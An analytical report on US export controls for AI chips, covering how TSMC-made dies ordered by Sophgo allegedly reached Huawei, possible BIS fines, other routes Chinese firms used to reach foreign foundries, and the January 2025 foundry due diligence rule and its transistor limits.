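Some of the warning signs were public before Sophgo placed its orders. In 2021 Taiwanese prosecutors raided Bitmain's operations in Taiwan and accused two of its affiliates of illegally recruiting chip engineers and doing research there. Four Taiwanese defendants pleaded guilty and paid fines, according to the Taipei Times. Sophgo and Bitmain share a co-founder, so the case was a good reason to look closely at Sophgo, even though it had nothing to do with Huawei.

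In another report, published in August 2024, the Taiwanese research institute DSET described Sophgo as a Bitmain affiliate and wrote that Bitmain aimed to challenge Nvidia in AI chips. The report came too late to help much, because most of the period in which Sophgo placed its orders had passed.

The die itself was the best clue that the order was suspicious. TechSpot argues that TSMC couldn't have known the dies would go to Huawei, but should have become suspicious when a small company known mainly for its links to Bitmain ordered a complex, expensive AI die. Heim goes further, arguing that TSMC should not have made a die with that design for any company headquartered in China.

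Some arithmetic supports Heim. Suppose that Sophgo's die was about as large as the main dies in the 910C, which cover 665 square millimeters. Under the thresholds in force since November 2023, a data-center chip of that size stays out of 3A090 only if its TPP is below

$$3.2 \times 665 = 2{,}128$$

That is 133 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC began making with a 7-nanometer process in 2020, performs 312 trillion on 826 square millimeters. With the same performance per unit of area, a 665-square-millimeter die would manage about 250 trillion. To be legal, Sophgo's die would have had to deliver only about half the performance per unit of area of a three-year-old Nvidia design, and customers rarely pay for that much advanced silicon without wanting more computing power from it.

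Red flag 19, with its limit of 50 billion transistors, might not have applied to the die. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, and at the same density the smaller die would have about 44 billion. Two of them in one package would be well over the limit, but TSMC would have had to know that the customer planned to combine two.

The size of Sophgo's order could also have prompted TSMC to ask who would buy the dies. If Heim's estimate is right, Sophgo ordered about six times as many dies as the number of accelerators that Cambricon, a much better-known AI chip company, hoped to produce in 2026.

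TSMC also had experience with Huawei's designs, having made the first Ascend 910, but it is not public whether the new die looked similar. TSMC says it eventually noticed that an order resembled Huawei's processor. It may have missed the resemblance earlier because it had nothing to compare the order with. Huawei says it never officially presented the 910B, so TSMC may not have seen inside one until TechInsights opened it.

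TSMC's defense is that a foundry can't find out enough about the chips it makes and who uses them. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC (2026) told investors that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final products and their users. It added that export controls often depend on features of a chip that a foundry "may not be able to verify independently". The previous year's report made the point about final users but not the one about verification. The new wording may be an ordinary risk disclosure, but it would also support a legal argument that Sophgo had misled TSMC about the chip.

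TSMC had little to gain from knowingly letting its dies reach Huawei. Moolenaar, again relying on SemiAnalysis, puts the value of Sophgo's wafers at roughly $500 million. That is around 0.3 percent of TSMC's revenue for 2023 and 2024, which came to about $160 billion. A deliberate scheme by TSMC therefore seems unlikely. Carelessness is more plausible, since senior managers may not give much attention to such a small customer.

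### What TSMC could owe

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. The maximum fine would be $1 billion if the wafers were worth $500 million, though the two figures may not be independent.

To punish TSMC for supplying Huawei, BIS would have to show that TSMC had knowledge of Huawei's involvement. BIS may have an easier case under 3A090. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so TSMC needed a license to send it a sufficiently powerful chip, whoever the final user was. TSMC could reply that Sophgo had given it false specifications, in which case the warning signs would matter a great deal.

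The date of each shipment may matter too, because a die with a slow connection to other chips could fall outside 3A090 until November 17, 2023. If Sophgo's die had a slow connection, or appeared to, TSMC may have needed a license under 3A090 only for shipments from that date on. The illegal transactions would then be worth less than everything Sophgo bought, and the maximum fine would be lower.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, called the reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing in February 2025. According to Warren, he testified in July 2026 that a manufacturer would violate US controls by providing advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company.

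Still, BIS often settles for much less than the maximum. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for sending Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay half the value of its sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Bosch had cooperated with the government and became the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

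In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over illegal exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security called it the second-highest penalty in its history. The law firm Fenwick notes that it was the legal maximum for about $126 million worth of goods.

| Company | What it supplied | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
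|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Hard drives for Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |
| Bosch | Goods and software for Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment for SMIC | About $126 million | About $252 million | 200% |
| TSMC | Wafers for Sophgo | Roughly $500 million (estimate) | None announced | 200% at most |

On $500 million worth of wafers, TSMC would owe about $136 million at Seagate's rate and $250 million at Bosch's. TSMC has a better excuse than Applied Materials because it can say that its customer deceived it, whereas BIS had told Applied Materials in a September 2020 letter that it needed a license to supply SMIC. TSMC also notified the authorities and has been answering their questions, so a fine of the full $1 billion would be harsh by the standard of these three cases. However, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets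 Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that fines are rising and that pending legislation could raise them further.

TSMC could afford even the maximum penalty of $1 billion. It absorbed losses of about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance from the January 2025 earthquakes without much trouble. The penalty would be about six times that, but only one percent of the additional $100 billion that TSMC promised in March 2025 to invest in the United States. Losing access to American technology would hurt TSMC far more, but that threat isn't very credible because Nvidia and other American chip designers need TSMC's factories to keep running.

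BIS usually begins a case like this by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which sets out the alleged violations, their value and how BIS calculated the fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. In April 2025, Reuters knew of no public action against TSMC, and as of early December 2026 the US government had announced neither charges nor a settlement.

TSMC's accounts don't suggest that a settlement is close. In its financial statements for the first quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) listed a patent dispute among its significant contingent liabilities, but no export-control case. This is weak evidence, because a company can leave out a claim it considers unlikely to succeed or too small to matter. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC still said it was cooperating with the authorities' requests for information and documents. In August 2026 Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty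 "potential".

In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. They also said that export-control fines were eighteen times as high as under President Biden, but they did not mention TSMC.

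## What other routes to foreign foundries have Chinese companies used?

Chinese companies have reached foreign foundries in several other ways, many of them legal. A designer whose chips fell outside the US controls could order from TSMC or Samsung in its own name. Others have ordered through foreign subsidiaries or companies that handle design work for a fee, and Huawei has allegedly used shell companies. Middlemen have also supplied high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

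| Route | Status under US rules |
|---|---|
| A BIS ruling that the chip is not controlled | Lawful and still open |
| A foundry's or packager's confirmation that the chip is below the limit | Lawful for Chinese designers until November 19, 2026, if the confirmation was true |
| An order through a design-service company | Lawful if the real customer could have the same chip |
| HBM bought before the controls of December 2024 took effect | Lawful, unless the seller knew it was for Huawei or another listed company |
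| HBM bought inside a weak chip | Disputed |
| A 3A090 chip for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, without a license | Forbidden since November 2023 according to BIS, though some companies doubted this in 2025 and 2026 |
| An order through a front for Huawei, without a license | Forbidden |

The seller usually has to get the license, so a foundry can make an honest mistake in filling an order that the customer placed fraudulently.

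### Chips below the limit

From January 2025, a Chinese designer had three lawful ways to overcome BIS's presumption that an advanced logic chip is controlled, according to an analyst quoted in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报 (*海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, 2026). The designer could ask BIS in advance to rule that the chip was not controlled. Otherwise, the foundry or a packager approved by BIS could confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS withdrew the two confirmation routes for Chinese designers in November 2026, but designers that already have a BIS ruling can keep ordering. ASR Microelectronics, which makes wireless chips, and SigmaStar, which makes surveillance camera chips, told investors that their production was continuing on this basis.

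The 30-billion-transistor limit is more than half the transistor count of Nvidia's A100, so a chip below it could still be a modest accelerator. But many of the chips made through this route were not accelerators. Most high-end phone processors have fewer than 30 billion transistors, and 经济观察报 reports that some makers of car and server chips adjusted their designs to stay below the limit. Adjusting a design in this way is ordinary compliance, like slowing a chip down so that it falls outside 3A090.

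Some of the AI chip designers still using TSMC's 7-nanometer process in November 2026 probably relied on the confirmations too. According to The Straits Times, Reuters could not verify their arrangements. But TSMC suspended some previously permitted orders when BIS withdrew the confirmations, which suggests that those orders had depended on them.

*美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that names two Samsung customers: Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. The report also says that some Chinese companies received chips without a license after an independent packaging or testing company confirmed that the chips were not controlled, but it does not explicitly say that Baidu and ByteDance did so. Samsung has since told some Chinese customers that it will hold back certain processors while it applies for licenses, according to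 Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). Samsung has not stopped supplying Baidu and ByteDance altogether, and the size of the halt is unconfirmed.

Baidu and ByteDance had both worked with TSMC before. *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, an article about the US order of November 2024, lists Baidu among the companies that had depended on TSMC and describes ByteDance as TSMC's partner on an AI chip. They may have turned to Samsung because TSMC became harder to use. A person close to Chinese AI chip companies told 经济观察报 that foreign customers had filled TSMC's advanced production lines and that its compliance checks were stricter than Samsung's. Samsung also limits how much it makes for Chinese designers, and some of them are still competing for a share of that capacity.

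Lawful orders can help Huawei as well. SemiAnalysis points out that the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi have their own processors made at TSMC, which frees more of SMIC's advanced production lines for AI chips. Checking customers for links to Huawei would not prevent this, because Oppo and Xiaomi are ordering the chips for themselves.

### Design-service companies

Some chip companies never deal with a foundry directly. They hire a design-service company, which can turn their plans into a layout, order the wafers, arrange the packaging and deliver finished chips. This suits an internet company that needs one or two kinds of chip and has no team to manage production. The foundry's order may therefore name a company in Taiwan or the United States even though the chip belongs to a customer in China.

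When a Chinese company uses a middleman, the foundry may know less about the real customer, and it can be unclear who designed the chip, though the same chips still need a license. Since November 2026, the evidence that a foundry may accept about a chip has depended on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains. If a Chinese company specifies a chip and a Taiwanese one draws the layout, either could claim to be the designer. A sensible foundry would check the design-service company's client as well as the company itself.

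According to The Straits Times, TSMC's new guidance requires closer checks on orders placed through intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the US, Europe and Japan. In October 2026, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said that customers may not sublet or auction their wafer capacity. He was talking about the shortage of advanced wafers, but the ban should also make it harder for an established customer to order wafers for somebody else.

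There is little public evidence that Chinese companies have used design-service companies to get forbidden logic dies. The most detailed allegation against a design-service company concerns memory.

### How Samsung's memory reached Huawei

Huawei needed HBM as well as dies. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* names Samsung as Huawei's most important source of HBM at the end of 2024. Until then, the US had no specific controls on HBM, and Samsung could sell it to most Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* mentions earlier reports that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling HBM2E, an older generation of Samsung's memory.

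SemiAnalysis thinks Samsung's Chinese customers passed its HBM on to Huawei. Samsung had largely failed to sell this memory to Western accelerator companies, so it had a commercial reason to welcome Chinese orders. The sales broke US rules only if Samsung knew the memory was for Huawei or another listed company, and SemiAnalysis does not show that Samsung knew.

On December 2, 2024, BIS announced that sellers would need a license to supply advanced HBM to any customer in China, or to any company elsewhere with a Chinese parent. It would review applications with a presumption of denial. Companies had until December 31 to comply fully. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks of HBM in all, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* puts the likely value of those 7 million at more than $1 billion.

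An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for

$$\frac{7{,}000{,}000}{8} = 875{,}000$$

accelerators. That is more than the 805,000 Ascends of all kinds that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. The 7 million may cover more than four weeks, since SemiAnalysis also describes Samsung as exporting all it could over the whole quarter, after months of press reports about the coming controls. Either way, the largest known transfer of HBM to China was probably legal for the most part, and BIS made it possible by announcing the controls before enforcing them.

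The 910C teardowns are consistent with this account, though they don't show when the purchases were made. The samples contained older memory, as one would expect from a stockpile, and Bloomberg Law reports that they included parts from both Samsung and SK Hynix.

Some HBM still reached China after the deadline. The new controls applied to stacks sold on their own, but once a packager had attached a stack to a logic die, the two counted as a finished chip, which could go to China if its computing power was low enough. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis described a trade that relied on this distinction, in a passage copied in SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese design-service company. Faraday had a packager combine the memory with a cheap logic die and shipped the result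 to China, where buyers could remove the memory and reuse it.

SemiAnalysis called these shipments "technically allowed", but that is debatable. US export regulations also forbid transactions meant to evade them, and SemiAnalysis later described the chips as non-functional. It is hard to see why anyone would buy a chip that doesn't work except for the memory attached to it. Whether each company broke the law would depend on what it knew and intended. (SemiAnalysis's own articles don't quite agree on the rule. The one from September 2025 says that it covered only memory more advanced than HBM2E, in which case nobody would have needed to disguise the HBM2E.)

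The public case against CoAsia and Faraday comes mainly from SemiAnalysis, which used the companies' revenue as part of its evidence. Unusual revenue can show that a company's business surged, but not what its customers did with the goods. The revenue later returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis believes the trade stopped after it disclosed the scheme, privately in January 2025 and later in public. It did not rule out other smuggling.

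### Companies in third countries

A Chinese company may own a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary may order chips outside the controls. For a 3A090 chip, however, the headquarters requirement also applies to the subsidiary, so a foundry that knows about the Chinese parent needs a license.

The foundry has a harder problem if the customer hides its parent company. In January 2025, *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Pan, 2025) reported that TSMC had stopped doing business with PowerAIR, a Singapore company. Three people familiar with the matter said that TSMC had been reviewing its customers after its die was found in Huawei's accelerator, and that the review had found a possible breach of US export controls.

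PowerAIR had registered in Singapore only in September 2023. It was listed as an engineering design and consultancy business, with an address in a downtown skyscraper. Pan could not reach it and found no official website, public phone number or email address. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ends contract with Singapore-based company over alleged Huawei ties* adds that TSMC could not identify the end user of PowerAIR's chips and suspected a connection to Huawei.

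That is suspicious, but it proves little. Many young chip companies are secretive, and a foundry under investigation has good reason to drop a small customer that it can't vouch for. Neither article identifies PowerAIR's owners or the chips it ordered, or gives the number that TSMC delivered. PowerAIR's orders needed a license if it was a front for Huawei, however slow the chips were, but they may have been legal if it was working for somebody else.

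TechNode's *TSMC halts supply of 7nm and below AI chips to mainland China* (2024) cites the Chinese outlet Icsmart for the claim that a sanctioned Chinese company had used "middlemen" to order AI chips from TSMC. This most likely refers to the Sophgo case, since the article appeared within weeks of the first reports about Sophgo.

SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* argued that Huawei was getting around TSMC's weak checks on end customers. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei was still using shell companies to have chips made at TSMC. It believed that these included the networking switches in the CloudMatrix 384 and a server processor, the Kunpeng 930, made with TSMC's 5-nanometer process. Neither is an AI accelerator, but TSMC would have needed a license for both under the Huawei rule.

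Huawei would have good reason to do this, because every wafer it gets from TSMC frees capacity at SMIC for the Ascend. But SemiAnalysis names none of the shell companies, and it presents the claim as its belief. The date of manufacture would also matter, as with the Ascend dies.

A Korean news article on the November 2026 rule, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), describes a similar scheme. It reports that BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia, dividing their chips so that each stayed below the transistor limit, and having them made in South Korea or Taiwan. The article gives no examples, so it is better evidence of BIS's concerns than of how often this happened.

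### Who owns the customer?

A foundry can look up a customer in a company register, but the register may list only the immediate shareholder. That shareholder may be a company in a country that doesn't publish owners' names, or a person holding the shares for someone else. Several related investors can also divide a stake so that none of them looks important. The customer may be too new to have a history the foundry can check, or it may change owners after the foundry has approved it.

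Checking who owns a company may also fail to show who controls it. One company can control another through loans or contracts, or by being its only real customer. Nobody has published evidence that Huawei owned any part of Sophgo.

Because BIS lists companies by name on the Entity List, a listed company could set up a new subsidiary that would not automatically face the same restrictions. BIS tried to change this with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies held at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025).

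The rule added up the stakes of different listed companies. If one held 30 percent of a chip designer and another held 25, the designer was covered. It also followed ownership down a chain. Suppose that a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which in turn owns 60 percent of a designer. The listed company's economic share of the designer is only

$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$$

but the rule would still cover the designer. The holding company is restricted because of who owns it, and it has a majority stake in the designer.

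The rule would have helped with newly formed subsidiaries, since BIS would no longer have had to find and name each one. It would have done much less about fronts, because a listed company could keep its stake in a front at 49 percent or have a friendly businessman own all of it. On the public evidence, the rule would not have stopped Sophgo's order, and too little is known about PowerAIR to say whether the rule would have applied to it.

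The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year, starting November 10, 2025. BIS estimated that the suspension would mean 245 fewer license applications. That figure understates the rule's effect because it leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned without applying.

The restrictions were due to return on November 10, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce with China. China in turn suspended its own controls on 16 American entities for another two months, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China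 extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The Affiliates Rule has evidently become leverage in trade talks. It will come back into force in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has told foundries to investigate their customers more thoroughly. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, calls for checks on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, this instruction has no 50 percent threshold, and it mentions control as well as ownership.

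TSMC's new guidance covers parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. The checks on packagers and shipping routes may be especially useful because a front company can list almost anyone as a shareholder, but its dies have to go to a real factory to be packaged, and TSMC can ask which one.

### Smuggled chips and rented computers

Chinese AI companies can also get computing power without ordering from a foundry. Smugglers divert finished accelerators that TSMC legally made for Nvidia, an American company. Checking who designed a chip doesn't stop this, because Nvidia did design it.

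Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in foreign data centers and use them over the internet, so the chips never enter China. 经济观察报 found that large Chinese internet and AI companies had planned or set up overseas training clusters totaling nearly 100,000 accelerators, mostly high-end Nvidia models.

To limit smuggling, the November 2026 rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet its conditions. To limit renting, it requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 2,400 of Nvidia's A100s. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

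Smuggling and renting Nvidia's chips don't help Chinese chip designers, which may lose a sale whenever a customer gets those chips instead. An analyst told 经济观察报 that the new limits on renting would gradually shift Chinese demand to domestic accelerators. The designers would then have more customers, but in the same rule BIS made it harder for them to use foreign foundries.

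## How can a foundry tell what chip it is being asked to make?

A foundry can use a customer's layout to measure the die, count the transistors and often recognize an accelerator. But the layout doesn't show how fast the chip will run, how many dies will share a package or who will use the product. The US limits for AI chips depend on speed and on everything in the package, so an honest foundry can still misjudge an order.

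In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to presume that almost any logic chip made with a modern process is a controlled AI chip, unless a source that BIS trusts confirms otherwise.

### What a layout reveals

A foundry usually receives the layout as a GDS file, which describes the shapes on each layer of the chip. A transistor forms where a gate crosses a strip of active silicon, so software can count the transistors by counting these crossings. The foundry can measure the die's area directly.

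The pattern also gives clues to the chip's purpose. An accelerator does the same arithmetic many times in parallel, so its layout repeats one block of multipliers and local memory over and over. A phone processor has separate areas for graphics, the camera and the radio. The use of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also shows in the layout, because the circuits that drive its data lines fill a long stretch of the die's edge. A stack typically has 1,024 of these lines, compared with 64 for the memory in a typical phone.

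These clues can mislead. Gaming GPUs and network switches also have repeated blocks, and a wide connection at the edge of a die may lead to another logic die instead of memory.

Speed is harder to judge. Suppose that a foundry finds 65,536 multipliers for 16-bit numbers on a die of 665 square millimeters. If the chip runs at one billion cycles a second, its total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of computing power, is

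$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 10^9 \times 16 \div 10^{12} \approx 2{,}097$$

Suppose a chip runs at one billion cycles a second, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,097 and a performance density of 3.15. It needs no license under 3A090, the control category for advanced AI chips. At two billion cycles a second, the same chip, made with the same masks, has a TPP of 4,194 and a density of 6.3, which puts it in 3A090.a, the strictest part of the category. The foundry could test whether the chip still works at the higher speed, but a designer may have good reasons for choosing a lower one, such as saving power.

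The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file. TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with one another, and those customers wouldn't want its engineers studying their designs.

A layout also doesn't show what software the chip will run, and it shows only one die of what may be a larger product. A customer could therefore keep each die just below 50 billion transistors, the warning level in BIS's red flag 19, and have another company combine the dies. BIS had concluded that some chips below that level could exceed the 3A090 limits on their own.

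BIS therefore looked for facts that a customer can't easily fake. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can work out how many transistors the finished chip has with the packager's help.

### A presumption about almost everything modern

The foundry due diligence rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had until January 31 to comply. It covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. Foundries choose their own names for their nodes, so BIS defined the 16/14-nanometer node using an industry roadmap from 2016.

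When a foundry or an outsourced packaging company (OSAT) wants to ship such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. It can't rebut the presumption with the customer's word alone. If it can't rebut the presumption, it needs whatever license a real data-center accelerator would need. Nobody else in the supply chain has to make this presumption, so a distributor that resells finished phone processors isn't affected.

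The rule also applied to customers outside China, because BIS had just extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips worldwide in its AI Diffusion Rule. On paper, a Canadian company's Wi-Fi chip started under the same presumption as a Chinese company's accelerator.

### Whose word the foundry may take

BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption, which differ in who vouches for the chip.

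| Who vouches | What they must confirm | Open to Chinese designers under the original rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a | No |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China | The finished chip is below the transistor limit | Yes |
| An approved OSAT that packages the chip | The finished chip is below the transistor limit | Yes |

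Approved designers are companies that BIS and other US agencies have vetted. The original list has 33, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm, Taiwan's MediaTek and Boeing. If an approved designer's datasheet indicates that a chip falls outside 3A090.a, the foundry can accept that, however many transistors the chip has.

An authorized designer gets the same treatment without being vetted. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly US allies, and it can't be located or have an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. It must also agree to supply the foundry with information to pass on to BIS. Singapore is in neither group, so PowerAIR, the Singapore company that TSMC dropped in January 2025, couldn't have qualified.

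BIS meant this status to be temporary. After April 13, 2026, a designer would be authorized only if it had applied to join the approved list, and its authorization would expire 180 days after it applied. This limit applied even if BIS had not finished reviewing the application, so an honest designer could lose its status because of a slow review.

Companies based in China can't apply to join the approved list. BIS argues that they could be heavily pressured to give foundries false information. A Chinese designer therefore had to rely on whoever packaged its chip. None of the 24 approved packaging companies (OSATs), which include Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor, is Chinese. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, advised Chinese designers to switch to these packagers.

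It isn't entirely clear where an approved OSAT had to package the chips. A foundry that packages a chip itself must do so outside China, but the paragraph on approved OSATs has no such condition. According to CSIS, TSMC took a cautious approach and stopped shipping orders that were to be packaged at factories in China, even if an approved company owned the factory.

BIS sometimes imposes license requirements by sending notices to individual companies. If it had exempted a chip from such a notice in the previous twelve months, the chip was also exempt from the new requirements, unless BIS took further action.

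A foundry still can't ship a real accelerator freely. If Nvidia says that its chip is in 3A090.a, the presumption is correct. BIS offered two exceptions from the license requirement for those chips, one for deliveries to companies from close allies and one for chips still being developed or manufactured. Both were available only if the designer was approved or authorized.

### The transistor limits

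The foundry or packager has to add up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the finished package. Memory dies don't count, and neither do logic dies made with older, planar processes. The total must be below these limits:

| Year in which the export is completed | Chip with HBM | Chip without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
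| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The limit for chips without HBM rises over time, presumably because ordinary chips keep gaining transistors. The dip in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. BIS set the 35 billion limit for exports "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion limit for 2029 onward, and it probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028. The drafting is careless elsewhere too. Under a literal reading of one paragraph of the regulation, foundries must presume that chips below the limit are controlled. BIS's explanation of the rule correctly applies the presumption to chips above the limit.

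There are two ways to count. The quick one multiplies the area of the die by the highest transistor density the process allows:

$$\text{approximate transistor count} = \text{transistor density} \times \text{die area}$$

This usually overestimates the number, since no real chip is packed that tightly throughout. If the result is still below the limit, the foundry can stop there. In close cases, it may use design software to estimate the number from the GDS file.

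### A phone processor and a die like the 910B's

Take a phone processor with a single die of 110 square millimeters, made with TSMC's N3P process, which reaches 224 million transistors per square millimeter. Its count is

$$224 \text{ million} \times 110 \approx 24.6 \text{ billion}$$

That is below 30 billion. Under the original rule, TSMC could make the chip for a Chinese phone company and ship it without a license once TSMC or an approved OSAT had packaged it and confirmed the number.

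A larger phone processor, of 140 square millimeters, would have 31.4 billion transistors at maximum density and fail the quick test. TSMC would then check the GDS file. If the real density were a fifth lower than the maximum, the chip would have about 25 billion transistors and pass.

Now take a die like the one that TSMC made for Sophgo, again assuming that it covers 665 square millimeters and is as densely packed as Nvidia's A100. The count is

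$$65.4 \text{ million} \times 665 \approx 43.5 \text{ billion}$$

The quick method would give an even higher transistor count, because it uses the maximum density of the process. One such die is far over the limit, so TSMC would have needed a license, which BIS would presumably have refused. Sophgo's order was below the old warning level of 50 billion transistors, which may be why BIS lowered the threshold to 30 billion.

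Cutting the die in half wouldn't have helped, because if both halves, with about 22 billion transistors each, went into one package, the packager would have to count them together. Sophgo also couldn't have overcome the presumption by taking delivery of bare dies and having them packaged in China, as may have happened with the 910B, because no Chinese packager's statement about the transistor count is accepted.

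### A small chip can still be a fast one

BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's own products give reason to doubt this. Divide the TPP of each by its transistor count, and then imagine a smaller chip that gets as much computing out of every transistor:

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion |
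| TPP | 4,992 | About 15,800 |
| TPP per billion transistors | 92 | 198 |
| TPP of a similar chip with 29 billion transistors | About 2,680 | About 5,740 |
| TPP of a similar chip with 10 billion transistors | About 920 | About 1,980 |

A scaled-down A100 with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of 2,680 and the same performance density as the original, about 6.04. At that TPP, a density of 5.92 is enough to put a chip in 3A090.a. The scaled-down H100 would have a TPP over 4,800, which puts it in 3A090.a whatever its density. Yet an OSAT could remove the presumption for either chip by truthfully confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

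This calculation is rough, because a small chip has to use a bigger share of its transistors for connections and control, and few Chinese designers can match Nvidia. The chip's real performance still determines whether it needs a license, so a foundry that recognized a scaled-down H100 couldn't ignore what it knew. But a dishonest designer could again understate the chip's speed and hope the foundry didn't notice, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve. The transistor limit makes this cheating less worthwhile, because each chip is smaller and the buyer needs more of them.

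### Checking the authorized designers

A designer in Taiwan or an allied country could also lie or be a front for someone else. BIS has not vetted the authorized designers, so it requires foundries to report on them every quarter. Each report lists the designer's name and contact details, and the names and quantities of the chips sold that are or might be in 3A090.a. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025. Foundries don't have to report on approved designers.

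The foundry must also fill in a form with 21 questions about the customer. Some are very basic, such as whether the company lacks a website, whether its email address lacks its own domain name, and whether the order is too large for a company of its size. Others are about whether any company in its corporate structure has its headquarters in China, whether its senior managers overlap with those of a listed company, and whether it is paying more than the market price. A "yes" to any question is a warning sign that the foundry has to investigate before going ahead.

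Both of TSMC's problem customers would have raised questions. Sophgo had used a Bitmain email address, and PowerAIR had no official website that a reporter could find. But a foundry only has to complete the form for authorized designers, and neither company could have been one. The form matters most for a front company in a country like Japan or Taiwan, whose order would otherwise look harmless. A well-prepared front can buy a domain name and put up a website in an afternoon, but the questions about ownership and payments are harder to get around if the foundry checks the answers.

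### Objections from the industry

The most common complaint was that BIS's rule covered too many chips. CSIS points out that a chip far below the performance limits could still be refused export if nobody with the right status could vouch for it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, arguing that these are unlikely to be used to train AI.

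That is true of most such chips, but a chip with the H100's performance per transistor would need only ten billion transistors to reach a TPP of about 1,980, at a performance density high enough for 3A090.a. As a fallback, the association suggested exempting these chips only if they had no HBM and no equally fast connection. That would be much safer, but some risk would remain because accelerators like Huawei's Ascend 950PR can do useful work with slower memory.

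The association also wanted BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. It argued that each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut up the wafer, so there is little risk of the die ending up in a more powerful chip. This argument is weak, because a packager can combine several dies. A better reason for the exemption is that a design might get only a few hundred dies from a batch. As a compromise, the association suggested a cap of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer for each production run. Six hundred dies is far fewer than the nearly three million that Sophgo is thought to have received, but a front company could use them to perfect a design before ordering in bulk elsewhere.

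Another objection concerns timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the OSAT's confirmation before it ships the wafers, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. The OSAT hasn't packaged anything by then, so it can only describe what it plans to make. The association asked BIS to let foundries ship to approved OSATs without a confirmation. This seems reasonable, since the OSAT has to overcome the presumption before it sends the finished chip on. But a problem might then emerge only after the foundry had made the wafers.

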